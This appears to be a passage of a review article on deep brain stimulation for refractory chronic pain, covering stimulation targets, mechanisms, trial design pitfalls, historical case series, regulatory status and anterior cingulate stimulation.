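# Deep brain stimulation and closed-loop decoding for refractory chronic pain

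## Refractory chronic pain and what stimulation is meant to do

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered generator in the chest sends electrical pulses through them. DBS is best known for treating Parkinson's disease, but pain was among its first uses. Shirvalkar, Veuthey and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain*, trace the earliest reports of relief to the 1950s, when doctors stimulating the brains of psychiatric patients found by accident that it dulled pain. Results since then have been mixed, and DBS for pain remains experimental or off-label (not approved by regulators for this use) worldwide, as Staudt, Yaghi and colleagues (2023) note in *Advancements in deep brain stimulation for chronic pain control*. Interest has revived partly because implanted electrodes can record as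 well as stimulate, so a device might detect a patient's pain and respond to it. The work also interests people who plan brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce a particular brain's working closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation might inherit the pain of the original, and doctors using DBS for pain are already trying to monitor and suppress pain inside a brain without removing tissue.

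### Chronic, neuropathic and refractory pain

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, defines chronic pain as pain that persists or recurs for more than three months (Barke, Korwisi and Rief, 2022, *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11*). *The IASP classification of chronic pain for ICD-11* (Scholz, Finnerup and colleagues, 2019) calls this threshold arbitrary but defends it on practical grounds, because no objective marker separates acute from chronic pain and drug trials already used the three-month rule to enroll patients.

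Neuropathic pain comes from damage to or disease of the nerves, spinal cord or brain pathways that carry bodily sensation. A burnt hand hurts because healthy nerves respond to injured skin, but neuropathic pain can occur in a hand with no injury. It can arise without a trigger or be set off by a light touch. For the diagnosis, the location of the pain must match the damaged nerve or pathway. Scholz and colleagues put its prevalence at 6.9% to 10% of the general population. Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers have no proven effect on it, so doctors start with certain antidepressants or the epilepsy drugs gabapentin and pregabalin. For many patients, these don't relieve the pain enough.

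Central post-stroke pain is a clear example of the problem. A stroke damages the pathway that carries pain and temperature signals to the cortex. The damage is often in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Part of the body on the side opposite the stroke begins to hurt, usually within months. Patients describe the pain as burning, freezing, electric or stabbing, according to the review *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain*. Over 90% of them also have an abnormal sense of temperature, according to another review, *Advancements in Modern Treatment Approaches for Central Post-Stroke Pain*. An arm can be both partly numb and painfully sensitive to cold.

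Estimates of how often central post-stroke pain occurs vary widely. Mendoza and Carmona (2026), in *Central Poststroke Pain*, cite figures of a third or more of stroke survivors, but the largest study they found identified 431 cases among 15,754 patients, or under 3%. The location of the stroke probably explains part of the gap. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* gives a range of 1% to 12% for strokes along the sensory pathways generally and 25% to 33% for strokes in the thalamus.

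Doctors infer that pain is refractory from the treatments that have failed, since no test can show it, and how many must fail is a matter of judgement. For *Towards a definition of refractory neuropathic pain for epidemiological research*, Smith, Torrance and colleagues (2012) surveyed a panel of pain specialists in three rounds of questionnaires, which nineteen completed. The panel agreed that a patient should have tried four drugs of known effectiveness, each for three months or until side effects ruled out an adequate dose. Treatment has failed if, for example, pain stays at 5 or more out of 10, or has fallen by less than 30%. Seventeen of the nineteen disagreed that three months of pain was long enough to call it refractory, but the panel did not agree on an alternative. Ten favoured more than a year, and eight thought duration irrelevant. Trying four drugs one after another for three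 months each would itself take a year. Surgeons tend to use the word more loosely, for pain that has lasted over three months and has not responded to the available treatments.

### Intensity, unpleasantness and the brain

The usual measure of pain is the numerical rating scale (NRS), on which a patient rates pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). A single rating doesn't separate pain intensity, which is how strong the pain is, from pain unpleasantness, which is how much it bothers the person. ICD-11 similarly uses separate 0-to-10 ratings for intensity, distress and interference with daily life. Barke and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old mechanic whose hands and feet hurt after chemotherapy, and who rates intensity at 7, distress at 7 and interference at 5.

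Intensity and distress match in his case, but they can differ. The most striking evidence comes from cingulotomy, an operation in which surgeons destroyed part of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In the case reports that Shirvalkar and colleagues review, patients kept their bodily sensation but no longer reacted emotionally to painful stimuli. These observations are old and uncontrolled, but they make it reasonable to ask which of the two ratings any brain treatment is supposed to lower, since a stimulator could lower one without lowering the other.

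They also suggest that different parts of the brain contribute different things to pain. Imaging studies support this. *Neuroimaging-Guided Insights into the Molecular and Network Mechanisms of Chronic Pain* (Yen and Chiang, 2026) lists changes in the thalamus, the insula, the ACC, the prefrontal cortex and the somatosensory areas, and describes chronic pain as a disorder of large networks. No single region has proved to be the source of pain. A change on a scan also does not establish that a region produces the pain, because the change may equally be a response to years of pain. Surgeons therefore have several plausible targets for stimulation and no decisive reason to prefer one.

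### The device and its settings

A DBS electrode, or lead, is a flexible insulated wire a little over a millimetre thick, with a row of metal contacts, commonly four or eight, near its tip. The surgeon passes it through a small hole in the skull to the chosen target. A cable under the skin of the scalp and neck connects it to the generator, which sits below the collarbone and looks much like a heart pacemaker. Clinicians program the generator wirelessly.

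Stimulation has four adjustable settings. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, in milliamperes or volts. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, usually tens or hundreds of microseconds. Frequency is the number of pulses per second. The choice of contacts determines where along the lead the current enters the tissue and which way it spreads.

The charge each pulse delivers is its amplitude multiplied by its width, so 3 milliamperes for 100 microseconds delivers 0.3 microcoulombs, and doubling either setting doubles the charge. A higher charge generally reaches fibres further from the lead. This can help if the lead lies slightly off its target, but it is undesirable if those fibres control speech or eye movement. Frequency sets the time between pulses, which is about 7.7 milliseconds at 130 pulses per second.

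There are too many possible combinations of settings for a clinician to try them all. Four contacts used one at a time, with ten amplitudes, five pulse widths and five frequencies, give 1,000 settings, and modern leads that can divide the current among contacts allow many more. Shirvalkar and colleagues describe the usual method as trial and error, with changes made only at clinic visits. Experience with earlier patients is a limited guide because, as Staudt and colleagues point out, no single target or set of parameters has worked across individuals, even for one kind of pain. Between visits, the generator normally runs on a fixed setting whatever the brain is doing (open-loop stimulation), whereas closed-loop stimulation varies with the activity the device records.

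### What the pulses may do

Nobody knows exactly how DBS relieves pain in the patients it helps. The simplest account is that a pulse with enough charge makes nearby nerve fibres fire, and the signal travels to wherever those fibres lead. This fits well with one of the classic targets, the periaqueductal grey (PAG) of the midbrain, from which the brain can damp pain signals in the spinal cord. Stimulation there would activate the patient's own pain-control system. *Review of the Treatments for Central Neuropathic Pain* (Sheldon, Olmsted and colleagues, 2022) mentions the related idea that DBS works by releasing the body's own opioids.

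Another account is that the pulses block or override abnormal firing. This idea comes largely from tremor surgery, where rapid stimulation of a spot in the thalamus has much the same effect as destroying it. Stimulation might work in a similar way on pain after a stroke. The review *Stroke-Induced Central Pain* lists, among the likely mechanisms of this pain, excess excitability in thalamic and cortical regions that have lost their normal input. Stimulation might silence the overactive cells, or it might mask their abnormal pattern with a regular rhythm that carries no information.

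The same electrode can both block and excite neural activity. A pulse can quieten a cell body while making the fibre that leaves it fire, so the region looks silent on a recording but still sends out a steady train of signals.

Other researchers consider the wider network as well as the tissue around the electrode. Shirvalkar and colleagues propose that chronic pain results from abnormal synchrony between the networks that handle its sensory, emotional and cognitive aspects, and that stimulation at several sites could disrupt this synchrony. This hypothesis is hard to test because almost any effective stimulation will change the activity of some network. But it would explain why a good result might depend on connections that differ between patients.

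Which of these accounts is correct affects how stimulation settings need to be tested. If the pulses only override abnormal firing, relief should stop soon after the generator is turned off. If they gradually change how a network behaves, relief could take days to build up and days to fade, and a clinician who tests each setting for ten minutes would miss the ones that work.

The older alternative to stimulation was to destroy tissue, and surgeons have cut or burnt the pain pathway, the thalamus and the ACC. Stimulation can be adjusted or turned off. If the pulses cause tingling in the face, for example, the clinician can lower the amplitude or move to another contact. A lesion cannot be reversed or adjusted, even if it leaves the patient with numbness or a new neuropathic pain, as Sheldon and colleagues warn it can.

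### Measuring relief

Researchers can also turn the stimulator off to compare the same patient with and without treatment. They need this comparison because a patient's pain rating often falls after the operation for reasons unrelated to the stimulation.

Studies usually report relief as the average fall in the pain rating or as the share of responders, meaning patients whose pain falls by a stated amount. Two large trials in the 1990s set this threshold at more than 50% after one year, and Shirvalkar and colleagues say that most modern trials still use it. Other studies accept 30%. The choice can change the result considerably, because a patient whose rating falls from 8 to 5 has improved by 37.5% and counts as a responder only under the 30% threshold.

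Placebo relief is the best-known kind of relief that can be mistaken for an effect of stimulation. It comes from expecting to get better and from the attention that surrounds a treatment, and brain surgery followed by months of close care involves a lot of both. The relief is real, and part of it depends on the brain's own opioids, so a drug that blocks opioids can weaken it. Signs of opioid release in a stimulated patient therefore do not prove that the pulses caused the release.

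Pain also fluctuates with sleep, mood and activity, and often for no visible reason. Over longer periods it may go away. Mendoza and Carmona cite a 2007 study by Hayes of pain-clinic patients with chronic neuropathic pain, of whom 78% still had it after six months and 56% after twelve. Those patients were being treated, and refractory cases presumably do worse, but the figures are a reason not to credit every improvement to the latest intervention.

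Chronic pain fluctuates, so patients recruited when their pain is at its worst will probably report less pain later, even if the device delivers no stimulation. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose a patient's pain averages 6 and varies between 4 and 8. She seeks surgery in a bad month, and the researchers record a baseline of 8. Her pain will probably be closer to 6 at the next assessment, and a drop to 6 would look like a 25% improvement.

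The remaining effect is specific to implants. Pushing a lead into the brain bruises the surrounding tissue, and for days or weeks the bruise can act like a small lesion and relieve pain before stimulation begins. Surgeons have often tested new leads for about a week, with the wires still outside the skin, before deciding whether to implant the generator, and this effect is strongest during that test. When the tissue heals and the pain returns, clinicians can easily mistake the change for tolerance, the loss of relief over time despite continued stimulation.

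To separate the effect of the pulses from all this, researchers use sham stimulation, a condition in which the implanted patient gets no effective stimulation and does not know it. In a sham-controlled crossover each patient goes through a period of real stimulation and a period of sham, some in one order and some in the other, and the result is the difference between the two. Four invented patients show how the arithmetic works, in NRS points:

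| Patient | Before surgery | Real stimulation | Sham | Sham minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Stimulation lowers average pain by only 1 point more than sham, and with only four patients that difference could easily be chance. Without the sham column, the treatment would look fairly successful, because average pain falls by 3 points and two of the four patients, A and B, reach the 50% mark. But B, who has the largest percentage improvement, improves just as much on sham, and C gains the most from stimulation despite missing the 50% mark.

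In a crossover trial, pain relief that outlasts stimulation carries over into any sham period that follows and makes the treatment look ineffective. Researchers may leave a gap between the periods, but they don't know for certain how long it should be. Patients may also guess which period they are in, because stimulating the sensory thalamus, which relays touch and pain, often causes tingling. Researchers can keep the amplitude too low to feel, but the real treatment may then be too weak to work. A crossover of a few weeks also cannot detect tolerance, which may take months or years to appear. Few doctors would keep a patient in severe pain on sham for a year, so most long-term results come from people who know their stimulator is on.

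## Stimulating the sensory thalamus and the periaqueductal grey

Most patients who have had DBS for pain have had it in the sensory thalamus or in the periaqueductal and periventricular grey (PAG and PVG). The sensory thalamus consists of the VPL nucleus, which serves the body, and the neighbouring VPM nucleus, which serves the face. The PAG surrounds a narrow fluid channel in the midbrain, and the PVG continues it upwards beside the thalamus. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts 22 published studies of DBS for pain, 17 of which used these targets. Surgeons stimulate the thalamus to try to replace a signal that injury has removed, and the PAG to try to activate the brain's own control over incoming pain.

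### Replacing lost sensation in the thalamus

Surgeons hoped to suppress abnormal firing in the thalamus, first by destroying part of it and later by stimulating it. Shirvalkar and colleagues trace the idea to the French neurologists Dejerine and Roussy, who had described pain after strokes in the thalamus.

Guy Mazars, a neurosurgeon in Paris, had a different reason for stimulating the same place. When an injury cuts a nerve, the thalamus stops receiving touch and position signals from that part of the body. Mazars thought the missing input itself caused some pain, and that an electrode could replace it. Yoshio Hosobuchi and colleagues in San Francisco then tried thalamic stimulation for anaesthesia dolorosa, severe pain in a numb part of the face, often because a surgeon has cut its nerve to treat an earlier pain. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* (Shirvalkar,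 Sellers and colleagues, 2020) reports that tingling from the electrode masked the pain in four of five patients within a few minutes. Anaesthesia dolorosa fits Mazars's theory well, since little sensation remains for the pulses to block.

Patients feel thalamic stimulation as tingling, which most find tolerable or even pleasant. Surgeons traditionally aim to make the tingling cover the painful area. The thalamus contains a map of the body, so moving the current by a millimetre or two can shift the sensation from the hand to the lip. The map differs enough between people that surgeons still have to ask patients where they feel the tingling. Halász, Sajonz and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive modeling of sensory responses in deep brain stimulation*, collected 3,359 reports of tingling from ten people with thalamic leads, eight with tremor or Parkinson's disease and two with chronic pain.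 They trained a statistical model to predict the sensations from the stimulation settings and the lead's position. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.60 for predicting whether new patients would feel anything, but only 0.31 for predicting where.

Stimulation for pain usually uses a lower frequency than DBS for movement disorders. Farrell, Green and Aziz (2018) report in *The Current State of Deep Brain Stimulation for Chronic Pain* that, in both the thalamus and the PAG, stimulation below about 50 pulses per second relieves pain and stimulation above about 70 makes it worse. Older practice varied more. The best guide to it is *Interventional procedure overview of deep brain stimulation for refractory chronic pain syndromes* (2010), an evidence survey by NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments. In the series it covers, surgeons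 used 5 to 100 pulses per second, at 1 to 8 volts and pulse widths of 100 to 800 microseconds.

Stimulation wasn't always continuous. Jean Siegfried, a Swiss surgeon who treated 112 patients between 1978 and 1985, had some of them use an external transmitter for about an hour a day. His later implants ran for 20 seconds and then paused for over six minutes, so they were on about 5% of the time. If his patients did get relief for the rest of the day, the effect must outlast the stimulation.

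Thalamic stimulation was meant for deafferentation pain, which follows the loss of sensory input from a part of the body. Siegfried reported that 14 of 21 patients with lasting pain after shingles became free of pain and painkillers. Yoichi Katayama and colleagues in Japan followed ten patients with phantom limb pain for between 2 and 18 years, and six had more than 80% relief. Their results for pain after a stroke were much worse, with only three of twelve patients reaching 60% relief. This may be because an electrode in the sensory thalamus has little healthy tissue to stimulate if the stroke has destroyed much of that area. Siegfried found that stimulation was less successful when the damage was larger.

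### Activating pain control from the midbrain

The case for stimulating the PAG began with a 1969 report in *Science* by David Reynolds. He had opened the abdomens of awake rats without anaesthetic drugs while stimulating their PAG, and they showed no sign of pain. Other researchers then found that PAG stimulation reduced the responses of rats and cats to painful stimuli. Donald Richardson and Huda Akil tried the method in patients in the 1970s. Stimulating the PAG relieved pain, but it could also cause fear and disturb eye movements, so they moved the electrode up to the PVG, where patients tolerated stimulation better.

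The anatomy explains how an electrode in the midbrain could relieve pain in a foot:

1. Nerve fibres from the foot enter the spinal cord and pass their signal to relay neurons in its dorsal horn, the rear part of its grey matter. The relay neurons send the signal up to the brain.
2. In the PAG, small inhibitory cells normally restrain the neurons that carry commands downwards. Opioids quieten the inhibitory cells and so release the output neurons. A stimulating pulse may make the output neurons fire directly.
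3. The output neurons excite cells in the rostral ventromedial medulla, a region at the base of the brain.
4. Fibres from the medulla run down the spinal cord to the dorsal horn, where they release serotonin and other transmitters. A parallel route through the pons releases noradrenaline.
5. In the dorsal horn, these transmitters make the incoming fibres release less of their own transmitter and make the relay neurons harder to excite. Some of this works through local cells that release enkephalin, one of the body's own opioids.

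As a result, fewer pain signals leave the spinal cord. The pathway can also increase pain, because some cells in the medulla amplify it, and a large electrode cannot target one effect without the other.

When the PAG is stimulated, patients typically feel warmth in the painful area instead of tingling. The main side effects involve the eyes, because the nuclei that control eye movement lie close to the PAG. In a series of 141 patients treated at both targets, 14% had double vision and 10% had trouble moving their eyes up or down, though NICE attributes these problems partly to an old X-ray technique that put air or dye into the brain's fluid spaces. Most of these problems were temporary. In another series of 122 patients, three had permanent trouble with eye movement, which the surgeon blamed on the position of the lead's tip.

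A pathway that acts on the spinal cord should work best when the pain signal comes through the spinal cord. Surgeons therefore stimulated the PAG and PVG for nociceptive pain, which healthy nerves produce in response to damaged tissue, as in cancer or many cases of back pain. Several teams gave patients morphine before the operation, on the theory that pain that responds to morphine would also respond to PAG stimulation. For deafferentation pain, surgeons stimulated the thalamus.

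This division now looks too simple. In 2002 Dipankar Nandi and colleagues in Oxford reported on four patients with pain after a stroke who were due to receive leads in both targets. In theory, PVG stimulation should do little for pain that begins above the spinal cord, yet these patients responded better to it than to thalamic stimulation. One explanation is that the PVG connects upwards to the thalamus as well as downwards to the spinal cord. But Clement Hamani and colleagues in Canada found the reverse in a group with mostly neuropathic pain. Of the thirteen patients who received a permanent generator, twelve used only the thalamic lead. Both groups are too small to settle the question.

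### Does the relief depend on opioids?

Opioids act on the downward pathway in both the PAG and the spinal cord, so researchers suspected that stimulation relieves pain by releasing the body's own opioids. They could test this with naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors.

Hosobuchi, Adams and Linchitz reported in *Science* in 1977 that naloxone reversed the pain relief from stimulation in five of six patients with PAG or PVG electrodes. They also found that patients who stimulated too much lost the relief and also got less benefit from opioid drugs. This cross-tolerance is what one would expect if stimulation and the drugs acted on the same receptors.

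Ronald Young and Vinicio Chambi challenged both findings ten years later. In a double-blind comparison, naloxone weakened the pain relief no more than a placebo did. They also looked for cross-tolerance. Twelve of the 45 patients in that group had become tolerant to stimulation over a year, but morphine still worked for them, according to a 2020 review by Shirvalkar and colleagues.

The blinded test deserves more weight, because a patient who knows that an injection is supposed to bring the pain back may well report that it has. The cross-tolerance results are harder to reconcile. The two teams' patients may have differed in how much opioid medication they had taken or how often they used the stimulator.

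Brain scans have since revived the opioid theory. Farrell and colleagues describe studies in which patients received a radioactive tracer that attaches to opioid receptors. Less of it attached in part of the PAG when the stimulator was on, presumably because the patients' own opioids had occupied the receptors. But placebo relief can also involve opioids, so the scans are hard to interpret if patients could tell when the stimulator was on. The scans also don't establish that the relief depends on opioids. Opioids may contribute in some patients while other mechanisms produce most of the relief, and researchers never expected thalamic stimulation to rely on them much.

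### Results in patients

The large series with the longest follow-up, published by Levy, Lamb and Adams in 1987, covered 141 American patients with electrodes in the thalamus, the PAG or PVG, or both. Treatment counted as successful in 83 patients (59%) six weeks after surgery, and in about 42 (30%) after an average of 80 months. Among patients with thalamic pain, mostly after strokes, successes fell from 14 of 25 to 6 of 25, and among those with pain from paraplegia, from 4 of 11 to none. Someone other than the operating surgeon collected the later results, using a ten-page questionnaire, which makes them more credible than most from this period. But NICE could not tell how many patients had been lost to follow-up, and its summary does not specify how much pain relief counted as success.

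The operation also caused bleeding inside the skull in five of the 141 patients, of whom one died and two were left with serious deficits. Seventeen patients had infections. Hardware has since improved, and surgeons now plan the lead's path on modern scans, but the risk of bleeding remains. Sheldon and colleagues report that up to a third of patients with a permanent implant eventually have the whole system removed, for various reasons.

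Other series reported better results by their own definitions of success. In a 1986 report on 122 patients, Hosobuchi counted treatment as a success if the patient could control the pain with the stimulator, with or without medication, and as a failure if the patient ever needed a narcotic. By that standard, PAG stimulation succeeded in 50 of 65 patients with pain from outside the brain and spinal cord. Krishna Kumar and colleagues in Canada followed 68 patients for an average of 78 months and reported lasting relief in 42. In an earlier report on 48 patients, they noted that pain control declined for two years and then held steady, so six-month results probably overstate the long-term benefit.

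Richard Bittar and colleagues pooled six series in 2005, including those of Levy and Hosobuchi. Of the 424 patients, 232 (54.7%) had long-term success. The success rate was higher for nociceptive pain (63%) than for deafferentation pain (47%). It was 79% for stimulation of the PAG and PVG, 58% for the sensory thalamus, and 87% for combinations of the PAG or PVG with the thalamus or the neighbouring internal capsule.

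The strong apparent advantage of the PAG and PVG in these figures does not come from a fair comparison. Surgeons usually chose the target according to the diagnosis, so patients whose pain was easier to treat were more likely to get a PAG electrode. The figures also cover only 319 of the 424 patients. Their average success rate of 72% is much higher than the average for all 424, so the figures probably leave out most of the patients whose first electrode test failed.

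### How the denominator changes the success rate

In most of these series, patients received a permanent generator only if they got relief in an early test, with the wires still outside the skin. The success rate therefore depends on whether the denominator includes everyone who had brain surgery or only those who passed the test.

In Bittar's analysis, the success rate for thalamic pain depends on which patients are counted. Forty-five patients had leads implanted, and 14 had long-term success. The success rate among those with a permanent generator was 58.3%, which implies that 24 patients received one (14 ÷ 24 = 0.583). The other 21 had brain surgery but did not receive a permanent generator. Including them lowers the success rate to 31% (14 ÷ 45). A HealthDay news story about the analysis reported that the test succeeded in about half of patients with post-stroke pain and that 58% of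 those with permanent implants had lasting relief. Both statements are accurate, but readers have to multiply the two rates to find the chance of benefit from the operation.

The same correction can be made for whole series:

| Series | Patients operated on | Passed the early test | Long-term success | Share of those who passed | Share of all operated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy (1987) | 141 | 83 | 42 | 51% | 30% |
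| Siegfried (1987) | 112 | 89 | 70 | 79% | 63% |
| Kumar (1997) | 68 | 53 | 42 | 79% | 62% |
| Bittar (2005), pooled | 424 | about 305 | 232 | 76% | 55% |
| Hamani (2006) | 21 | 13 | 5 | 38% | 24% |

Siegfried's 70 successes include 28 patients who improved but still had some pain. In Levy's series, the early test was relief at six weeks. The last column is the one that matters to a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

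In 2024, Huang, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues collected individual results for 663 patients with DBS or motor cortex stimulation. The abstract, on a Stanford Health Care page, gives a test success rate of 81% for DBS, so any success rate that counts only patients with a permanent implant still leaves out about one in five.

The early test can also select the wrong patients, because inserting a lead can relieve pain by itself. In nine of Hamani's 21 patients, pain fell by 60% to 100% after the surgeon inserted the leads and before anyone turned on the current. The pain came back after a median of three months.

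### The Oxford series

The largest modern results come from Oxford, where Tipu Aziz and Alexander Green led a programme that offered both targets. In 2013, Sandra Boccard and colleagues reported that they had implanted leads in 85 patients and followed 59 of them for an average of almost 20 months. Medical Xpress' *For some, deep brain stimulation brings lasting improvement in neuropathic pain* (2013) reported lasting benefit in about two-thirds of eligible patients. Two-thirds of 59 is about 39 patients, or 46% of the 85 who had surgery.

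Benefit in this series meant an improvement on the EQ-5D, a short quality-of-life questionnaire, rather than a fixed drop in pain. Farrell and colleagues, two of whom led the Oxford programme, add that pain fell by about half in the patients who improved. They defend the broader measure by arguing that a partial reduction in pain can change a patient's life and still count as a failure under the 50% rule. Patients who wrote to NICE made the same reasonable point. But quality of life can improve for many reasons, so this measure needs a sham comparison at least as much as a pain rating does.

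Eight of nine patients with phantom limb pain improved, as did 16 of 23 with post-stroke pain, four of seven with spinal cord injury and three of six with injury to the nerves of the arm. The post-stroke result was better than in three other series. Long-term success was six of 25 in Levy's series and one of five in Kumar's. In Hamani's, four of eight patients passed the early test, but none was still using stimulation at the last follow-up.

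Several differences could explain this gap. The Oxford surgeons often used the PVG, which may suit post-stroke pain better than the thalamus, as Nandi's small study suggested. They also followed patients for less time than Levy did, used a more generous definition of success and excluded patients without follow-up data. Nobody has run a trial to separate these explanations, so the Oxford figure justifies testing PVG stimulation after strokes, but it is too early to expect 70% of patients to benefit.

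### Why the multicentre trials did worse

Medtronic, the leading manufacturer of DBS devices, sponsored two trials across many hospitals, and Coffey (2001) published the results in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Chronic Pain*. The first enrolled 196 patients, and the second, which used a newer lead, enrolled 50. *Deep brain stimulation versus motor cortex stimulation for neuropathic pain* dates the first to 1989–1993 and the start of the second to 1992, although some reviews put the first in 1976. The trials introduced the 50% threshold at one year and aimed for at least half of patients to reach it, but neither trial met that target.

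Both trials also lost patients to follow-up. Two years after surgery, the first trial had results for only 30 of its 196 patients. Of these, 18 (60%) had at least 50% relief, as did five of the ten who remained in the second trial. The success rate rose as patients left, probably because those who got no relief had less reason to return. If none of the missing patients in the first trial had that much relief, its rate at two years would be 18 out of 196, or 9%. The true rate is presumably somewhere between 9% and 60%, but it can't be determined with 85% of the patients missing.

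The same thing can happen less visibly in a case series, where the surgeon reports on whichever patients still attend the clinic. The reported success rate also depends on when patients are assessed. The Medtronic trials judged everyone at one year, whereas follow-up in Bittar's pooled series ran from one month to 15 years. A patient who was doing well after a month could count as a long-term success, even though about half of the early successes in Levy's series later failed.

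Definitions of success also differed. The trials set a threshold in advance, while Bittar kept whatever definition each surgeon had used in the pooled series. Surgeons with good results also probably published them more readily than surgeons with bad ones, although this is hard to prove.

Bittar's pooled success rate is 76% when only patients who passed the early test are counted, and 55% otherwise. The first Medtronic trial also judged success only among patients who received the permanent generator, according to *Deep brain stimulation versus motor cortex stimulation for neuropathic pain*. Its success rate was still below 50%, so this way of counting explains less of the gap between the pooled series and the trial than it might seem to.

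The mix of diagnoses makes both sets of results hard to interpret. Kumar's series consisted largely of people with failed back surgery syndrome, in which pain persists or returns after spinal operations. Of these patients, 32 of 43 had lasting improvement, while none of the three patients with spinal cord injury and none of the three with pain after shingles improved. The average for the whole series therefore mainly reflects the patients with failed back surgery syndrome. In the Medtronic trials, only about 30% of patients had purely neuropathic pain, and the rest had a wide range of conditions. Since nociceptive pain responded better in Bittar's analysis, this mix should, if anything, have improved the trials' results.

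The Medtronic trials may have used the wrong stimulation settings. Shirvalkar and colleagues report in their 2018 review that the trials used fixed settings of 100 to 130 pulses per second. In the Oxford surgeons' clinical experience, frequencies that high make pain worse. If they are right, the trials tested a poor version of the treatment. But no large blinded trial has tested this claim, and it isn't enough on its own to show that the treatment works.

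Neither the trials nor the case series had a sham condition, so its absence does not explain the difference between them, though it probably makes both sets of results look better than they should. The few attempts at a within-patient comparison had mixed results. Nandi and colleagues turned the stimulator on and off five times during the test week in each of their four patients. With it on, average pain scores fell from between 8.4 and 9 to between 5 and 5.8 in three patients and barely changed in the fourth. Green and colleagues later tested seven patients individually and found lower pain ratings in six, but only four of them also improved on a longer pain questionnaire.

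Serge Marchand and colleagues ran a stricter, placebo-controlled test of thalamic stimulation in six patients. Farrell and colleagues report that pain intensity improved with placebo but not with real stimulation. Although the study was too small to show that thalamic stimulation never works, it does show that patients with these implants can get real placebo relief, which the large series never controlled for.

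### Approval and current use

DBS for pain predates the modern US system for approving medical devices. Manufacturers began selling fully implantable stimulators in the early 1970s, according to NeuroNews International's *Deep brain stimulation for neuropathic pain is an efficacious therapy*, and many hospitals adopted them. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask manufacturers for more evidence that DBS helped with pain, and in 1989 the agency ruled that they would need clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. The device lost a place on the market that it had held without passing such trials, which is a more accurate description than the "withdrawal of an approval" found in some accounts.

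After its trials failed, Medtronic did not apply for approval to sell DBS for pain. It had a better market in movement disorders. *Next generation bioelectronic medicine* recounts that the FDA approved Medtronic's system for essential tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease a few years later. Doctors can see whether the treatment works for tremor, which often stops within minutes of turning on the current, but they have no such visible sign for pain.

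American surgeons can still implant an approved DBS device off-label for pain if they judge it medically appropriate, and researchers can test one in a trial as an investigational treatment. The evidence has not changed enough to alter this status. *Treating Chronic Pain with Deep Brain Stimulation* (2023) finds tentative support in recent data but still no high-quality evidence.

European practice has been more permissive, though not very different in scale. The specialists who advised NICE in 2010 were uncertain whether the procedure worked and knew of no randomised trials, and one estimated that fewer than 10% of specialists performed it. NICE's 2011 guidance nevertheless allowed British surgeons to offer it, with the normal arrangements for consent and audit, to patients whose pain had resisted other treatment. A few European centres have continued to perform it. Both pain patients in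 the study by Halász and colleagues had surgery in Freiburg, Germany, in 2019 or 2020, and each received one lead in the sensory thalamus and another in the PVG or PAG.

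## Stimulating the anterior cingulate and ventral striatum to reduce suffering

Surgeons stimulate the sensory thalamus or the PAG to reduce the sensation of pain. Some have instead stimulated the ACC or the ventral striatum, a region deep in the front of the brain that helps control emotion and motivation, to make pain less distressing without changing the sensation. If this works as intended, a patient's arm still burns, but the burning no longer upsets or preoccupies her.

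### From cingulotomy to stimulation

The idea came from operations that destroyed brain tissue. In the late 1940s surgeons tried frontal lobotomy for intractable pain, with some success, according to *The Cerebral Localization of Pain*. In the 1960s Foltz and White tried cingulotomy, a smaller operation, on 16 patients whose pain was especially emotional. Only two had poor results, though the surgeons had no objective measure of pain. Later results were good but less impressive. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* cites an analysis by Sharim and Pouratian in which 149 of 224 patients (67%) had significant relief after the operation, as did 87 of the 156 (56%) with at least three months of follow-up.

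Surgeons have used cingulotomy mostly for people dying of cancer, because it is irreversible and often has side effects, even in patients who get no relief. In *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues (2017) explain that a stimulator in the same place seemed a reasonable option for patients with decades to live.

Animal experiments support a link between the ACC and unpleasantness. Shirvalkar and colleagues describe work by Johansen and Fields in which damage to the front of the ACC weakened rats' learning from a painful experience. Chemically exciting the ACC produced the same kind of learning without a painful stimulus. *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia* reviews other rodent studies in which researchers used light to activate certain ACC cells. The animals behaved as if anxious and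 depressed, but it took no more force than before to make them withdraw a paw.

In these experiments, however, exciting the ACC made the animals feel worse. Bursts of electrical pulses at 100 per second even made rodents freeze as if afraid. If similar pulses help patients, they presumably disrupt the ACC's activity instead of adding to it.

Spooner and colleagues treated the first published patient, who had pain after a spinal cord injury, with leads in the ACC on both sides and another in the PVG. ACC stimulation at 130 pulses per second relieved his pain better than PVG stimulation at 20 pulses per second. It also improved his mood and reduced his need for painkillers. One patient can't establish much, but the comparison with a classic target in the same person made the ACC worth trying in others.

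### The Oxford cingulate series

Aziz's team in Oxford implanted its first ACC patient in February 2007. The surgeons considered the thalamus and the PVG suitable for pain in a well-defined part of the body and wanted a target for widespread pain. Several of their ACC patients had already had DBS at one of the older targets. Few patients benefited at first. The surgeons then refined the target, put a lead in each hemisphere and used stronger stimulation. From late 2011, 14 of 16 patients reported appreciable benefit during the trial week and went on to a permanent implant.

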